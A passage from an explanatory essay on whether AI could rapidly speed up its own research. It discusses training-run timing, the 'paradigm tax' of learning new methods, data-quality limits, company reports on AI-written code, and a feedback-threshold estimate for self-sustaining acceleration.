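Experiments and training also take time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. With four runs a year, 10 OOMs of progress in a year would require each generation to improve on the last by 2.5 OOMs, while 3 OOMs would require only 0.75. Developers could use some of their gains to shorten the runs, or keep improving the same model with post-training. Davidson and Houlden's results hardly changed when they included the need to retrain in their simulation.

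Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is more doubtful about the fastest scenarios. He shows that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. Once developers can't shorten that time any further, faster-than-exponential growth would probably end. This rules out very little of what Davidson and Houlden forecast, because their model has a ceiling and their main results concern 3 to 10 years of progress.

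### Learning what no person has written

In the Forethought analysis, Davidson also expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to have uneven abilities. They would be faster and know more than human researchers, but would still need many more examples to learn something new. Much of their skill would come from the enormous amount that people have written about current methods.

If these systems then invented a replacement for the Transformer, their successors would have no textbooks, tutorials or working code to learn it from. AI systems might become worse than people at using their own inventions. Adding a paper about the new method to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough, because today's models learned about Transformers from millions of examples, not from the original paper. Davidson calls this burden a "paradigm tax". Developers could have AI write many varied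 examples, but that would take computation they don't currently need to use.

The other problem is data quality. Developers now improve training data by filtering out poor text and paying experts to record how they work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. These methods can bring data up to the level of the best human work. To go further, AI would have to produce better work than any it was trained on.

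It seems possible for a model to surpass its teachers where answers are easier to check than to find. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so the data it learns from can be better than anything its teachers produced. A model can also think about a problem for a long time, and developers can train its successor to give the same answer quickly. Both methods are harder to apply where success takes months to judge.

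Davidson concludes that data problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months, and each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so each would still take less time than the one before.

The argument fails if the handicap grows. With r at 1.2, each software doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last, so a handicap that grew by 4% per doubling would turn the acceleration into a slowdown. The handicap might well grow for a while as AI research moved further from anything people had written about. It could also shrink, because developers would be working on systems that learn from fewer examples. Davidson points out that data in many fields is already close to the best human level, and progress does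 not seem to have slowed in those fields.

He would be surprised if these problems made the whole process take more than twice as long. But if every step took twice as long in the 11-OOM case above, the first year would bring about 2.4 years of progress instead of 4.4, which is less than the 3 years that Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

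AI companies report that the way they work is changing very rapidly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, it also reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI, and in July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

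These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster research goes. Code is only part of the work, and a company may use far more AI because it has become cheaper or more convenient. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 also failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the feedback directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

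(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress)

Progress accelerates on fixed inputs if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research inputs, which is set to 1 because both have grown about threefold a year. The second is how much each additional index point raises research productivity. The third is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises roughly 2.7-fold (one unit of its natural logarithm), which is about 6.5. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more index point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

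Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would require a more than ninefold gain.

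The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, equivalent to about 2% to 4% per point. The effect on research would be smaller still, because people's work is only one input to research.

However, the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess when post-training is included, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's figure would then meet the threshold, but METR's would not. But OpenAI's 100-fold growth suggests that research inputs are now growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

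Both groups of researchers conclude that AI has not yet reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration, but that it is getting closer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without this feedback, and that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, so the speed of progress alone wouldn't show whether AI has reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how quickly their algorithms improve. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r for current language models instead of adjusting a number from image recognition.
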